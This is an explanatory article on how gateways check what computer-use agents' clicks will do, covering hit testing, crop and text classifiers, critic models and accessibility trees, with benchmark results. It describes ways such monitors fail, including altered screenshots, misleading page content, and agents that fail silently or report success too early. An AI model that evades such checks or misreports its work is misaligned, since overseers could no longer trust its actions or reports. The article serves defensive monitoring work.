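# How a gateway can tell what a computer-use agent's clicks and keystrokes will do

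## Why does a click say so little about what it will do?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. It needs no special connection to a program, so it can work in almost anything that has a window. Google suggests data entry, web application testing and price research as uses in the guide to its Computer Use tool. An agent that can fill in a form can also pay an invoice, delete a folder or write to a customer, so developers put software called a gateway between the agent and the machine. The gateway lets each action through, blocks it or pauses it for a person to review. It has to judge what an action will do, but it receives a click as a position on the screen.

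### The agent loop and the gateway's place in it

An agent works in a loop. In the version Google documents for its Gemini models, the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model proposes a raw action, such as a click at x 450, y 120, a key press or a string to type. The program carries out the action in a browser, on a phone or on a desktop, then sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

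OpenAI describes a loop of the same kind and cautions that the status "completed" on a call means only that the model has finished writing it. The developer's program still has to execute the call, and the gateway sits between those two steps.

A gateway protects little if some actions can bypass it. Computer security has called the remedy "complete mediation" since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give the rule as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

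Agent developers now follow this rule. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a runtime in which the model can act only through tools that pass a set of checks, so the runtime can refuse a call before it reaches the machine. OpenAI's computer tool returns an ordered list of actions in a single call. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a script that can mix clicks with loops and conditions. A gateway that checked only once per reply would approve a whole batch of clicks in one decision.

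Complete mediation, then, gives the gateway an occasion to judge every action. It does not supply anything to judge by.

### Two calls compared

The call `delete_file(path)` names an operation and the object it acts on, while `click(x, y)` gives only a screen position. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of a standard through which programs offer tools to AI models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent calls `delete_file`, and the user's software lists the files to be deleted before anything happens. The server that offers the tool may also label it as destructive, but such labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mislabel its tools. Even then, a gateway can check the operation and the path.

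A gateway can be quite exact with arguments of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that intercepts every request an agent makes through it and evaluates the request by the user's identity, the tool and the tool's input parameters, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a tool named `process_refund` only when the user is John and the amount is below $500. The accompanying text sets the limit at "$500 or less", so it allows a refund of exactly $500 but the rule does not. Any careful reader can catch this mistake because the rule is about an amount of money, which is stated explicitly.

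No corresponding rule works for a click. "Permit `click` when x is below 500" is valid syntax, but it would allow a click on anything on the left of the screen. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to access rules based on tool names and arguments, because a command such as `click(450, 320)` has no meaning without the screenshot and such rules cannot interpret coordinates.

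An agent's other commands carry little more information than a click. Google's current models have twenty commands for operating a browser. `navigate` carries a web address, and `type` carries the text to enter. The others carry at most positions, keys, distances and waiting times. No command has a field for a recipient, a file or a sum of money. Each has a field called `intent`, in which the model writes a one-sentence explanation of the step, but that explanation comes from the same agent the gateway is supposed to check.

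### From coordinates to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to email this week's report to one colleague, Maria. The agent opens a mail program in the browser, starts a message, fills in the recipient and attaches the report. The final step, the input after which the effect takes place, is a click on "Send". An effect is a change that an input causes outside the screen, such as moving money, sending a message, deleting a file or granting access.

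The model proposes a click at (450, 120). These are not yet pixels. Google's models place points on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in both directions, whatever the size of the screen, and the developer's program converts them. On a screen 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, the sum is

x = 450 ÷ 1000 × 1440 = 648
y = 120 ÷ 1000 × 900 = 108

so the program clicks at pixel (648, 108). Other systems count differently. The interface in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) takes pixel positions in the image shown to the model, forbids the model to use a normalised grid, and leaves it to the executing program to map the position to the desktop. OpenAI tells developers who shrink a screenshot before sending it to map the model's coordinates back again. If a gateway took Google's (450, 120) for pixels, it would examine a spot 198 pixels to the left of the real click, so it needs the convention before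 it can even find the place.

A gateway can't tell what a click will do from its coordinates alone, either. In Google's sample, the click at (450, 120) lands on a search box, where the agent is about to type a travel destination. In the mail program, a click at the same coordinates lands on "Send".

Next the machine has to find what lies at the pixel. The browser's window system delivers a mouse event to the window under the cursor, according to the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Keyboard focus determines where a key press goes. Google's *Input is coming to the Compositor* explains that Chrome's browser process receives the event first but has only its type and position, because a separate renderer process handles the page's content. The renderer then performs a hit test, which uses records made when the renderer painted the page to find the control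 at that point. That control is the click's target. Where several things overlap, the topmost one normally receives the click; *Scenic input* gives this as the usual rule in Fuchsia, an operating system from Google. A dialog box that has just opened over the "Send" button would therefore take the click.

The browser then runs the event handler, the application code that responds when someone activates the control. Looking up which handler belongs to a button often doesn't reveal what a click on it will do. Google describes a common practice among web developers of attaching a single handler to the page's topmost element and having it decide what to do based on which element was clicked. On such a page, an observer learns almost nothing from knowing that a click on "Send" will run a handler, since a click on "Discard" runs the same one.

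In a typical web mail program, the handler collects the recipient, subject, text and attachment and sends them in a request to the mail server. The server accepts the request and delivers the message and the report to Maria.

The hit test used the coordinates to find the target, and the request to the server doesn't need them. The recipient came into play only when the handler ran. The gateway handles the click before either step, so it has the coordinates but not the recipient, which determines whether the click is a good idea.

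### Four questions about one click

A gateway that is to rule on the click needs to answer four questions:

1. Which control will receive the input?
2. What does that control do?
3. What will the effect be, with the data now on the screen?
4. Did the user want that effect?

Keeping them separate is useful because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the next, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

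The control that receives the input may not be the one the agent intended. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as first choosing an action and then finding the place on the screen where that action belongs, which researchers call grounding. In the paper's example, a shop owner tells an agent to copy a customer's review into the Description field of a product page. The agent may correctly choose the Description field, but a misleading advertisement on the page may still lead it to coordinates inside the Title field. If asked what it was doing, the agent would give a sound answer, even though the review would be in the wrong field.

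The application's code determines what a button does, and the label is only a clue. In one mail program, clicking "Send" sends the message at once. In another, it may first open a warning about an empty subject line, so that the message isn't sent until the next click. A gateway that correctly finds a button marked "Send" under the cursor has identified the click's target, but its prediction of what the code will do is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

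A click's effect depends on more than the button clicked. In each row below, the agent emits the same raw action, which clicks the same control and runs the same handler.

| Recipient field | Attachment | Raw action | Effect | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, the colleague | This week's report | Click at (648, 108) | Maria receives the report | Yes |
| Another Maria, a customer | This week's report | Click at (648, 108) | The report leaves the company | No |
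| The all-staff mailing list | This week's report | Click at (648, 108) | Everyone receives the report | No |
| Maria, the colleague | Last week's report | Click at (648, 108) | Maria receives the wrong file | No |

The first row differs from the others only in two fields that the agent filled in several steps earlier, not in the action itself. Each of those inputs was harmless when the agent made it, because typing a name into a draft sends nothing to anyone. A gateway that judges each input by itself can therefore approve them all and still let the message reach the customer's inbox.

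The last column needs a different kind of evidence, the user's original request, because the screen doesn't show what the user wanted. If the user had asked to send the report to all staff, the table would be different. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a click classifier on thirteen scenarios from an earlier benchmark of harmful computer use. The classifier blocked all seven harmful clicks, but it also blocked two of the six harmless ones, a legitimate "Send" and a move to the trash that the user had requested. They think such errors can't be eliminated at the level of the click, because the button looks the same in harmful and harmless use. Thirteen scenarios are too few to give an error rate, but this explanation would apply however many scenarios were tested.

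A real case shows that the questions about effect and user can have different answers from the others. Fortune, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reported that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The tip form worked as its makers intended. The problem was that it sent tips to real police, and no one had wanted to tell them anything.

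Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe a system that translates each action into a record of its effect. Its entries include the operation, resource, recipient, quantity and purpose. For the running example, the record would contain something like "send, this week's report, to Maria, one message". A gateway can apply a rule to this record, instead of to the click, as easily as it can apply AWS's rule to a refund. However, the translation relies on an inventory prepared in advance, in which every handler in the graphical interface has its own translator. Zhu and Wang state that their construction does not work out what an arbitrary program does. Their reference inventory covers sixty routes to an effect, and an agent on the open web will meet many buttons that no inventory covers.

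### When the gateway has only the name of the tool

Without such a record, a gateway can still apply rules to the click tool itself. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a gateway for tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, has a catalogue entry for *click_screen*, a tool that clicks at given screen coordinates. PolicyLayer rates it as high risk because a click might submit a form, confirm a deletion or authorise a transaction, depending on what the screen shows at the time. It recommends a cap of ten calls a minute.

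The cap stops an agent stuck in a loop from clicking dozens of times a minute, which is the danger PolicyLayer has in mind, and it slows any damage the agent does. But ten clicks a minute is still six hundred an hour, and sending the report to Maria takes only one click on "Send". Because the cap limits how often the agent clicks and not what it clicks, the gateway would allow that click even if the recipient field held the all-staff list instead of the right address.

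PolicyLayer's gateway offers other settings, but they are also blunt. Denying the tool rules out an agent that works by clicking. Requiring approval for every call interrupts a person for each menu opened and each field selected, and if the gateway has only coordinates to show, that person learns only that the agent is about to click at (648, 108). The labels in the Model Context Protocol are blunt too, because a server sets them once for the whole tool. A tool without labels counts by default as one that may change things, destroy them and reach the outside world. That description fits a click tool, but it is the same whether the click lands on "Send" or on the arrow that opens a calendar.

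A click's effect is much easier to predict when the developer knows the page, as one of OpenAI's code samples shows. An agent has to open the pickup details for a parcel on a small test page. Before each action, the developer's program looks up the rectangle occupied by the one permitted control and allows a left click only if the coordinates fall inside it. The program repeats the check immediately before clicking, in case the page has moved. This takes only a few lines of code, and it suffices because the developer wrote the page and knew that the control only reveals a locker number and a pickup code. In somebody else's mail program, the same code could confirm that a click lands on "Send", but the message could still be addressed to the wrong person.

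## What can a gateway learn from the pixels?

A gateway that has a screenshot can check what is at the coordinates of a click. In the mail program, the click at (648, 108) lands on a button marked "Send". This method needs no special support from the application, so it works in a remote desktop session or a twenty-year-old accounting program as well as on a web page. The gateway can compare the area around the click with pictures of known buttons, read the label with text recognition, or pass the whole screenshot to a second vision model and ask whether the action makes sense.

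### Crops and labels

Liu and colleagues, whose classifier blocked a legitimate "Send", cut out a square of 100 by 100 pixels centred on the click. In the running example the square runs from 598 to 698 across and from 58 to 158 down. An image encoder turns this crop into a list of 384 numbers, and similar pictures yield similar lists. The gateway holds two sets of reference crops, one of restricted buttons and one of permitted buttons. It measures how close the new list is to each stored one by the cosine of the angle between them, and the nearest reference decides:

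block if max cos(crop, restricted references) > max cos(crop, permitted references)

They drew buttons for the restricted set in warning colours, with labels such as "Delete All" and "Disable Firewall". The permitted set had green "Save" buttons and grey "Cancel" buttons. A classifier of this kind mostly recognises visual style, so it will have trouble with a program that has a grey "Delete" button.

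Text recognition goes for the word. The gateway runs a recogniser over the crop, gets back "Send" and looks it up in a list that might also hold "Pay now" and "Delete". Anyone can write and check such a list, and a gateway that stops the click can show a person the word instead of a pair of coordinates. But a button marked "OK" takes its meaning from the dialog around it, most of which a small crop cuts away. Many toolbars have only icons, and a recogniser gets nothing from a paper plane. (Where the application describes its controls in an accessibility tree, the gateway may be able to read the name there.)

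Icons are hard for vision models too. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL found only 14.1% of the requested icons in computer-aided design programs, and 40.6% with a method that made it inspect parts of the screen more closely. A newer open system, *GroundAnything* (2026), reaches 71.9% on such icons. In these tests the model has to locate an icon from a description, whereas a gateway knows where the click will land and has to work out what is there, but both tasks depend on recognising the icon.

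### An image channel and a text channel

Liu and colleagues treat a misdirected click as a security problem, which they call the "visual confused deputy". Norm Hardy's confused deputy, from 1988, was a program that held legitimate authority and misused it on someone else's behalf. In the visual version, the agent has permission to click and approves an action based on its reading of the screen, but a different control is at those coordinates. The agent may have misjudged the position, the screenshot may not match the display, or the screen may have changed since the screenshot.

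Their defence runs outside the agent and judges each click through two channels. The image channel is the crop classifier. The text channel compares the agent's written reasoning for the step with ten descriptions of dangerous actions, such as "permanently delete all files from the system", and ten of safe ones. The gateway blocks the click if either channel flags it as dangerous. Both channels together take about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, while an agent takes from 200 milliseconds to tens of seconds to decide on its next step, so checking every click adds little delay.

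The main test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark built on professional software such as Photoshop and Blender. Each screenshot had one correct simulated click and three wrong ones, for a total of 1,040 cases.

| Rule | Wrong clicks blocked (recall) | Correct clicks allowed (specificity) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image channel decides, text channel can add a block | 87.4% | 88.8% | 0.915 |
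| Image channel alone | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.889 |
| Both channels must match | 69.9% | 71.5% | 0.779 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked clicks that were wrong. The text channel's extra blocks caught 34 more wrong clicks and added no false alarms. Used alone, with one set of descriptions for all 26 applications, the text channel blocked every click. Instructions like "select UV mapping mode" are neither safe nor dangerous, so they gave it no basis for telling right clicks from wrong ones.

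An F1 of 0.915 is less impressive than it sounds, because three quarters of the test clicks were wrong. A rule that blocked every click would have scored 0.857, with 100% recall and 75% precision. On Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, the image channel was right in 75% of cases, the same as blocking everything. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small toolbar icons that look alike. They also mention that the crops of correct targets there overlap with "random crops", which suggests that the simulated misses fell at random places on the screen. A real agent may be more likely to hit a neighbouring control, such as the Title field instead of the Description field, and both crops would then show an ordinary text box.

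In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, half of them dangerous, around grey buttons marked "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" and "Run", whose appearance doesn't show whether a click is dangerous. The image channel allowed all 20 clicks, including the 10 dangerous ones, for an F1 of 0. The text channel sorted all 20 correctly, for an F1 of 1.0, but its material was easy to classify. In the dangerous "Send" scenario, the agent's reasoning was "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that has picked the wrong Maria would write, in good faith, that it is sending the report to Maria, so its reasoning wouldn't reveal the mistake.

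The classifier's results on OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use, also look weaker on inspection. It caught seven harmful clicks and blocked two harmless ones, but Liu and colleagues count only one of the seven catches as a real mismatch, in which the agent clicked "Install Now" when the intended target was "Cancel". In the other six, the classifier flagged a button that looked dangerous. In two of those six, the harm lay in which file the agent had selected or attached, which the crop didn't show.

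They acknowledge that the classifier handles one click at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over several harmless clicks, and that it doesn't examine the body of an email or a command typed into a terminal. They don't claim it would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. It also recognizes only the looks and phrases in its reference sets, which somebody has to compile for each deployment, and adding more references can make it worse. In a version that compared averages instead of nearest matches, doubling the number of text descriptions reduced the harmless OS-Harm clicks it allowed from three of six to one.

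### How often do agents click the wrong control?

A checker for wrong clicks is more useful if agents misclick often. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues expected such errors to persist for the foreseeable future. They cited 2025 results on ScreenSpot-Pro, in which the general model GPT-4o scored 0.8% and the specialist Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 43.6%.

Those scores are now out of date. ScreenSpot-Pro gives a model a screenshot and an instruction, and the model has to name a point inside the right control. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) cites a score of 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and *GroundAnything* gives 93.2%. Phoulady and Phoulady's own system, which combines smaller open models, leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with 85.3%. It reaches only 72.2% on another benchmark, UI-Vision, so the problem isn't solved everywhere.

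Other benchmarks score whole tasks by the state the agent leaves the desktop in. In June, a table by R&D World (2026) listed OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* tested models on 55 OSWorld tasks with 126 ways of connecting the model to the desktop. GPT-6 Astra averaged 88.3%, but its score ranged from 58.0% to 94.4% depending on the connection. OpenAI reports that its model scored 72.6% on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

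None of these numbers measures how often agents click wrongly in everyday use. ScreenSpot-Pro's 7% miss rate comes from crowded professional programs, and a mail program has fewer and larger buttons. An agent can also miss and recover, or click accurately while following a bad plan. Still, the task scores put a rough limit on the rate of uncorrected errors. An agent that made two uncorrected errors per hundred clicks would complete a 25-click task without one only 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60% of the time, well below the 88% task score. For ordinary software, two wrong clicks per hundred seems a fair guess, including those the agent notices and corrects.

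### From test rates to false alarms

Suppose 20 of 1,000 clicks land on the wrong control. At a recall of 87.4%, the dual-channel classifier stops 0.874 × 20 ≈ 17 of them and lets the other three through. At a specificity of 88.8%, it also stops 0.112 × 980 ≈ 110 of the correct clicks. A person who reviews the 127 stopped clicks will find nothing wrong with about six out of seven, and will probably start approving them without looking.

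The classifier is the same as in the test. Only the mix of clicks has changed, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on that mix:

| Wrong clicks per 1,000 | Wrong clicks stopped | Correct clicks stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (the test) | 656 | 28 | 96% |
| 70 (GPT-6 Astra's miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro) | 61 | 104 | 37% |
| 20 | 17 | 110 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 111 | 4% |

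So as agents get better at clicking, a larger share of alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate falls. If an agent makes 20 wrong clicks in 1,000, that rate would have to fall from 11.2% to about 1.8% for half of the stops to be justified.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the task. If each check has a probability ε of stopping a correct step, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) calculates a 72.3% chance for a 5% false-alarm rate over 25 steps. At the dual-channel classifier's rate of 11.2%, the chance over the same 25 steps is 95%.

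Abrich, who works for a company that builds software for such agents, also tried step-by-step checking on 120 recorded desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The agent had failed without reporting it in 57 of them, and the other 63 were clean. A vision model that checked every step stopped all 63 clean runs. A much smaller model that checked only the steps that change something stopped 38.1% of the clean runs and 35.1% of the failed ones, so it did no better than chance. After Abrich adjusted it to how each session normally looks, it stopped 17.5% of the clean runs and 26.3% of the failed ones.

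Abrich concludes that a gateway should check only those few final steps. In a task with two final steps, a false-alarm rate of 11.2% gives a 21% chance of a false stop instead of 95%. But the gateway must be able to recognize which steps are final. If an agent means to click "Save draft" but clicks "Send", a gateway that relies on the agent's plan to identify final steps won't check the click.

### A second model as critic

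A larger vision model can do more than match a crop, because it can take in the whole screen, the user's request and the steps so far. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a critic of this kind. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and does two jobs at each step.

Before the agent chooses an action, the critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved. The agent reads the record and proposes its next action. If this is a click, the software draws a red X on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates. The critic first names the text or icon under the centre of the X, then compares it with the agent's description of its target. Next it predicts how the screen will change and judges whether the change serves the user's request. If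 the critic grades the click "Good", the click goes ahead. If the grade is "Bad", the critic also gives one of twelve error types and an explanation, and the agent tries again.

The red X is there because models are poor at relating bare coordinates to a picture. When Lee and colleagues trained the critic without it, an agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. They also hid the agent's description of its action in 30% of the training examples, because critics tend to treat the description as accurate. In one of their cases, an agent described a click on the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. An earlier critic approved the click based on the description, while theirs detected the contradiction.

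The critic raised Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate on web, mobile and desktop tasks from 41.4% to 50.4%. Lee and colleagues tested the critic's two jobs separately on the web tasks. Most of the gain there came from the record, which alone raised the success rate from 30.5% to 42.9%. The check on proposed actions alone raised it to 35.1%. In a timing test with another agent, the critic lengthened the average step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

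Helping an agent is a different job from guarding a machine, however. On OS-Critic-Bench, a set of actions that people have marked as correct or flawed, the critic rejected only 1.9% of the correct actions, and 89.7% of its rejections were right. Its overall accuracy was 59.3%. The share of flawed actions that it caught follows from these three figures. Let c be the share of correct actions in the test, and r the share of all actions that were flawed and that the critic rejected:

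r ÷ (r + 0.019c) = 0.897, so r ≈ 0.165c
0.981c + r = 0.593, so c ≈ 0.52 and r ≈ 0.086

Flawed actions made up the other 48% of the test, and the critic caught about 18% of them (0.086 ÷ 0.48). Lee and colleagues call this conservative, and it suits an assistant that mustn't disrupt an agent that is acting correctly. A gateway that used the critic on the 1,000 clicks above would stop about 19 correct clicks, far fewer than 110, but only about 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the flawed actions in OS-Critic-Bench include clumsy choices as well as misplaced clicks.

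People also find the task hard. Three of the researchers looked at a sample of screenshots, each paired with one action from a successful run and one that a model had deliberately spoiled. Their majority vote agreed with the label about 72% of the time.

### Mistakes that agent and checker share

A second opinion helps most when it makes different errors from the first. Phoulady and Phoulady tested a system that asks a model to find a control on the full screen, then asks it again with an enlarged view of the area around its first answer. When the two answers were more than 1% of the screen's width or height apart, the second was wrong 40.3% of the time. When they were closer than that, the second was still wrong 9.8% of the time. In 113 of those 117 errors, the first answer was also wrong. A gateway that used the agent's own model as its checker would probably have approved most of those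 clicks.

Comparing the answers of two models detects errors better than asking one model twice. In Phoulady and Phoulady's tests, a random wrong answer showed more disagreement than a random right one 81% of the time with two models, and 72% of the time with one model asked twice. The second model doesn't have to be stronger. In their main set-up it was weaker, and it still corrected some of the first model's errors. A gateway could use this method by giving a second model the agent's description of its target, asking where that target is, and comparing the answer with the proposed click. This would catch a click on "Catalog" that the agent described as "Sales", but not an accurate click on a target the agent was wrong to choose.

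An error in a screenshot can also mislead both the agent and the gateway if the gateway checks the same file that the agent's model received. Someone who controls the software that delivers the screenshots could even alter them on purpose, and a gateway with the same copy would then approve the agent's click. A gateway does better if it captures its own screenshot directly from the display just before the click. That screenshot also shows any dialog that opened while the model was deciding, though the screen may change again before the click lands.

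*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies this separation to finished work. Its verifier takes fresh screenshots and shares neither prompts nor reasoning with the agent. It looks for visible evidence that the agent made the requested change and checks that fields the agent should have left alone still show the same values. This is a sound way to catch an agent that reports success too early, but it can't stop the agent from sending a message, because the check runs afterward.

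A fresh screenshot doesn't help when the display itself is misleading. In the example by Choudhary and colleagues, the advertisement that led an agent into the wrong field of a product page would also appear in the gateway's screenshot. Fresh screenshots can also differ from the expected picture for trivial reasons. Abrich ran 105 tests over a Windows remote desktop, which sends the screen as compressed video. No change to a wrong record got past the checks, but they caused 40 false stops. Ten of these came from shifts of one or two pixels, and thirteen from a text cursor or a picture that hadn't settled yet.

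### What the picture leaves out

Even if a gateway reads a fresh screenshot perfectly, it learns only what the program has drawn. Many mail programs show only "Maria" in the recipient field, so a colleague and a customer with that name look identical in the screenshot. The address that distinguishes them is in the program's memory. Similarly, reports from different weeks may all appear as "report.pdf" when attached.

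Abrich puts this in terms of information theory. Let Y be whether the task really succeeded, O the screenshot and S the visible state of the active window. If the deciding fact is somewhere else, such as an unopened tab or a closed mail folder, then I(Y; O | S) = 0. This means that once the visible state is known, the screenshot adds no information about the outcome, so a better model would not help. On 160 runs in four applications that were new to the model, using a pair of screenshots from the start and end of each run raised the chance of ranking a failed run as more suspicious than a clean one from 63% to 79%. Abrich attributes about 45% of the failures to files, mail folders or settings that pixels alone could not reveal.

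The event handler isn't visible either, so a critic has to predict what a button will do from how such buttons usually behave. Lee and colleagues saw how unreliable such guesses are when they prepared their training data. They normally told the model that wrote the explanations what each successful click had done. When they made it guess, it often invented the result, and the success rate of an agent using a critic trained on those explanations fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. The finished critic can misread a result even after the action. In one case, an agent tried to delete an alarm on a phone but only closed its settings panel, and the critic recorded a successful deletion.

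Two buttons can also match pixel for pixel and do different things. Suppose the agent has two drafts open side by side, and one "Send" button sends the report to the colleague and the other to the customer. The gateway can't tell the buttons apart from crops, and if both recipient fields read "Maria", it may not be able to tell the drafts apart from the full screenshot either.

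## What does the accessibility tree add?

Two "Send" buttons that look identical in a screenshot are separate objects inside the mail program, and other software can often tell them apart. Operating systems and browsers let a program publish a structured list of its controls, called the accessibility tree. It exists for screen readers, which read a window's contents aloud to blind users. Screen readers have depended on such trees for three decades, according to *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026). A gateway can use the same tree to look up the control under a click instead of recognising it from a picture.

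### What a node holds

Each control has an entry in the tree, called a node. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, list its typical contents: a role such as button or text field, a readable name, a value, states such as enabled or focused, a place in the hierarchy, a position on the screen and the actions the control supports. In the mail program, the node for "Send" might look like this:

```
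role       button
name       "Send"
state      enabled, not focused
position   x 612 to 684, y 92 to 124
actions    press
inside     dialog "New message"
```

The click at (648, 108) falls in the middle of this rectangle. A text recogniser would also have found the word "Send", but not whether it belonged to a working button, a disabled one or a heading. The last line of the node is useful too. With two drafts open, the gateway can trace each "Send" to its own dialog and read the recipient field there. That makes a rule like this possible:

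```
pause for a person if
    role = button
    and name = "Send"
    and the "To" field in the same dialog is not "maria@company.example"
```

This is nearly as exact as a rule about an operation with a named recipient, but it depends on the mail program putting the full address in the tree. If the field's value is only "Maria", the colleague and the customer are as hard to tell apart as they were in the screenshot.

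An agent that can use the tree may not need coordinates. It can choose a node and invoke its press action, which macOS calls `AXPress`, so the gateway receives the target with the request. Most agents still click at a point, and the gateway has to find the node at that point itself.

### From a point to a node

Each platform has a call that performs a hit test for outside software:

| Platform | Interface | Call | Position it takes |
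|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | UI Automation | `ElementFromPoint` | On the desktop |
| macOS | Accessibility (AX) | `AXUIElementCopyElementAtPosition` | From the top left of the screen |
| Linux | AT-SPI | `atspi_component_get_accessible_at_point` | On the screen or in a window, starting from a given node |
| Browser page | DOM | `document.elementFromPoint` | In the visible part of the page |

Here too, the coordinates must match what each call expects. In the running example, (648, 108) is measured from the top left of the page, so the browser call can use it directly. If the page begins 80 pixels below the top of the screen, the Windows call needs (648, 188). On a Mac with a high-density display, accessibility positions and screenshot pixels use different scales. The data pipeline in *ScaleCUA* (2025) multiplies every position from the Mac's tree by the screen's scale factor to match the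 screenshot.

The node at the point is often too small a piece. A click on "Send" may land on the text inside the button, and the text node has no action of its own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, faced this problem with AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks recorded by people, because its actions contain only coordinates. Their rule has three steps:

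1. Take all visible nodes whose rectangles contain the point.
2. Choose the deepest one in the hierarchy, breaking ties by drawing order and then by smallest area.
3. If that node isn't clickable, move up to its nearest clickable ancestor.

The rule found a node for 99.92% of the clicks, though not necessarily the right one. It had to move up to an ancestor for 43.71% of the clicks. For another 18.42%, the tree marked neither the node nor any of its ancestors as clickable, although a person had clicked there during a task. A gateway therefore can't assume that a click on a "non-clickable" node will do nothing.

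In a browser, the gateway can use either the Document Object Model (DOM) or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's working copy of the page's HTML, and `document.elementFromPoint` returns an element from it. It contains everything on the page, including wrappers, styling and hidden fields. The browser derives the accessibility tree from the DOM by leaving out most of the layout and working out a role and a name for each remaining element. For example, a `<button aria-label="Send">` containing a picture of a paper plane appears as a button named "Send", because the `aria-label` attribute sets the name for screen readers. A plain `<div>` that a script has made clickable may have neither a useful role nor a name.

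The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. In tests by Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (*Read More, Think More*, 2026), the model's input averaged 6,720 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step with the tree and 56,653 with the HTML. But other elements intercepted fewer of the models' clicks with the HTML, which included the stacking order of overlapping elements. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used this order to identify the element on top. A gateway that uses the browser's hit test gets the topmost element anyway, but one that searches a saved copy of the tree has to determine the order itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that the copy may also include off-screen controls.

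### The parcel-pickup driver

OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample allows a left click only inside one control's rectangle, which it gets from the DOM. The driver, the code that carries out the agent's actions, finds the page's `summary` element (the clickable line "Show pickup details") and gets its position and size from the browser. The click passes if left ≤ x < left + width and top ≤ y < top + height. It fails if the browser returns no rectangle or if the agent holds a key while clicking.

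If the line has moved by the second check, the driver raises an error instead of clicking. Typing, dragging, scrolling and key presses always raise an error. The program also blocks all of the page's network requests, so a mistaken click couldn't send anything to a server.

The check tests whether the click falls inside the permitted control's rectangle, but not whether that control would receive the click. If a dialog covered "Show pickup details", the line would keep its rectangle, so the driver would allow a click that went to the dialog. This is hardly a danger on a test page that the developer wrote, but it is a danger in a mail program. A more careful driver would also call `document.elementFromPoint` and require the result to be the permitted control or an element inside it.

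### Tactile's order of evidence

Outside such a test page, the tree will contain only some of the controls. Tactile, the open-source tool that Liu, Zhong and Shi released in July 2026, therefore combines the tree with the picture. It uses accessibility data first, where the application supplies it. It uses text recognition when a control has no useful name, or when visible text is the better clue. It falls back on vision for canvases, remote desktops and buttons that have only an icon.

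Tactile gives the agent a ranked list of possible targets, each labelled as coming from the accessibility tree, recognised text or vision. If the recognised word "Send" overlaps a button in the tree, Tactile can merge them into one target with both labels. After an action that changes something, it reads the screen again and looks for signs of success, such as a closed dialog. It keeps a full record of each step, so a developer can check whether the right target was missing from the list or the agent passed it over.

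A gateway could also use these source labels, allowing a routine click when the tree and the recognised text agree and checking more closely when vision is the only evidence. Tactile's policy already splits risky actions into separate steps: locating the target, drafting, verifying and submitting.

Liu, Zhong and Shi tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on desktop tasks in macOS. The agent had up to 100 steps per task:

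| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Key controls have useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Accessibility data missing or unreliable | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The gain was larger where the tree was good. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 150 tasks, 36 of them in the last row. If so, the improvement in that row is two tasks.

In a second test, on 96 tasks, Codex rose from 38.5% to 50.0% and Anthropic's Claude Code from 33.3% to 43.8%. Two open-source agents also improved, OpenCode from 33.3% to 40.6% and Goose from 41.7% to 43.8%. These gains are harder to interpret because the score "with Tactile" takes the best result for each task from three settings, one of which didn't use Tactile. The score therefore can't fall below the baseline, and some of the improvement may come from more attempts. Liu, Zhong and Shi describe the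 score as an upper bound.

### Screenshot, tree or both?

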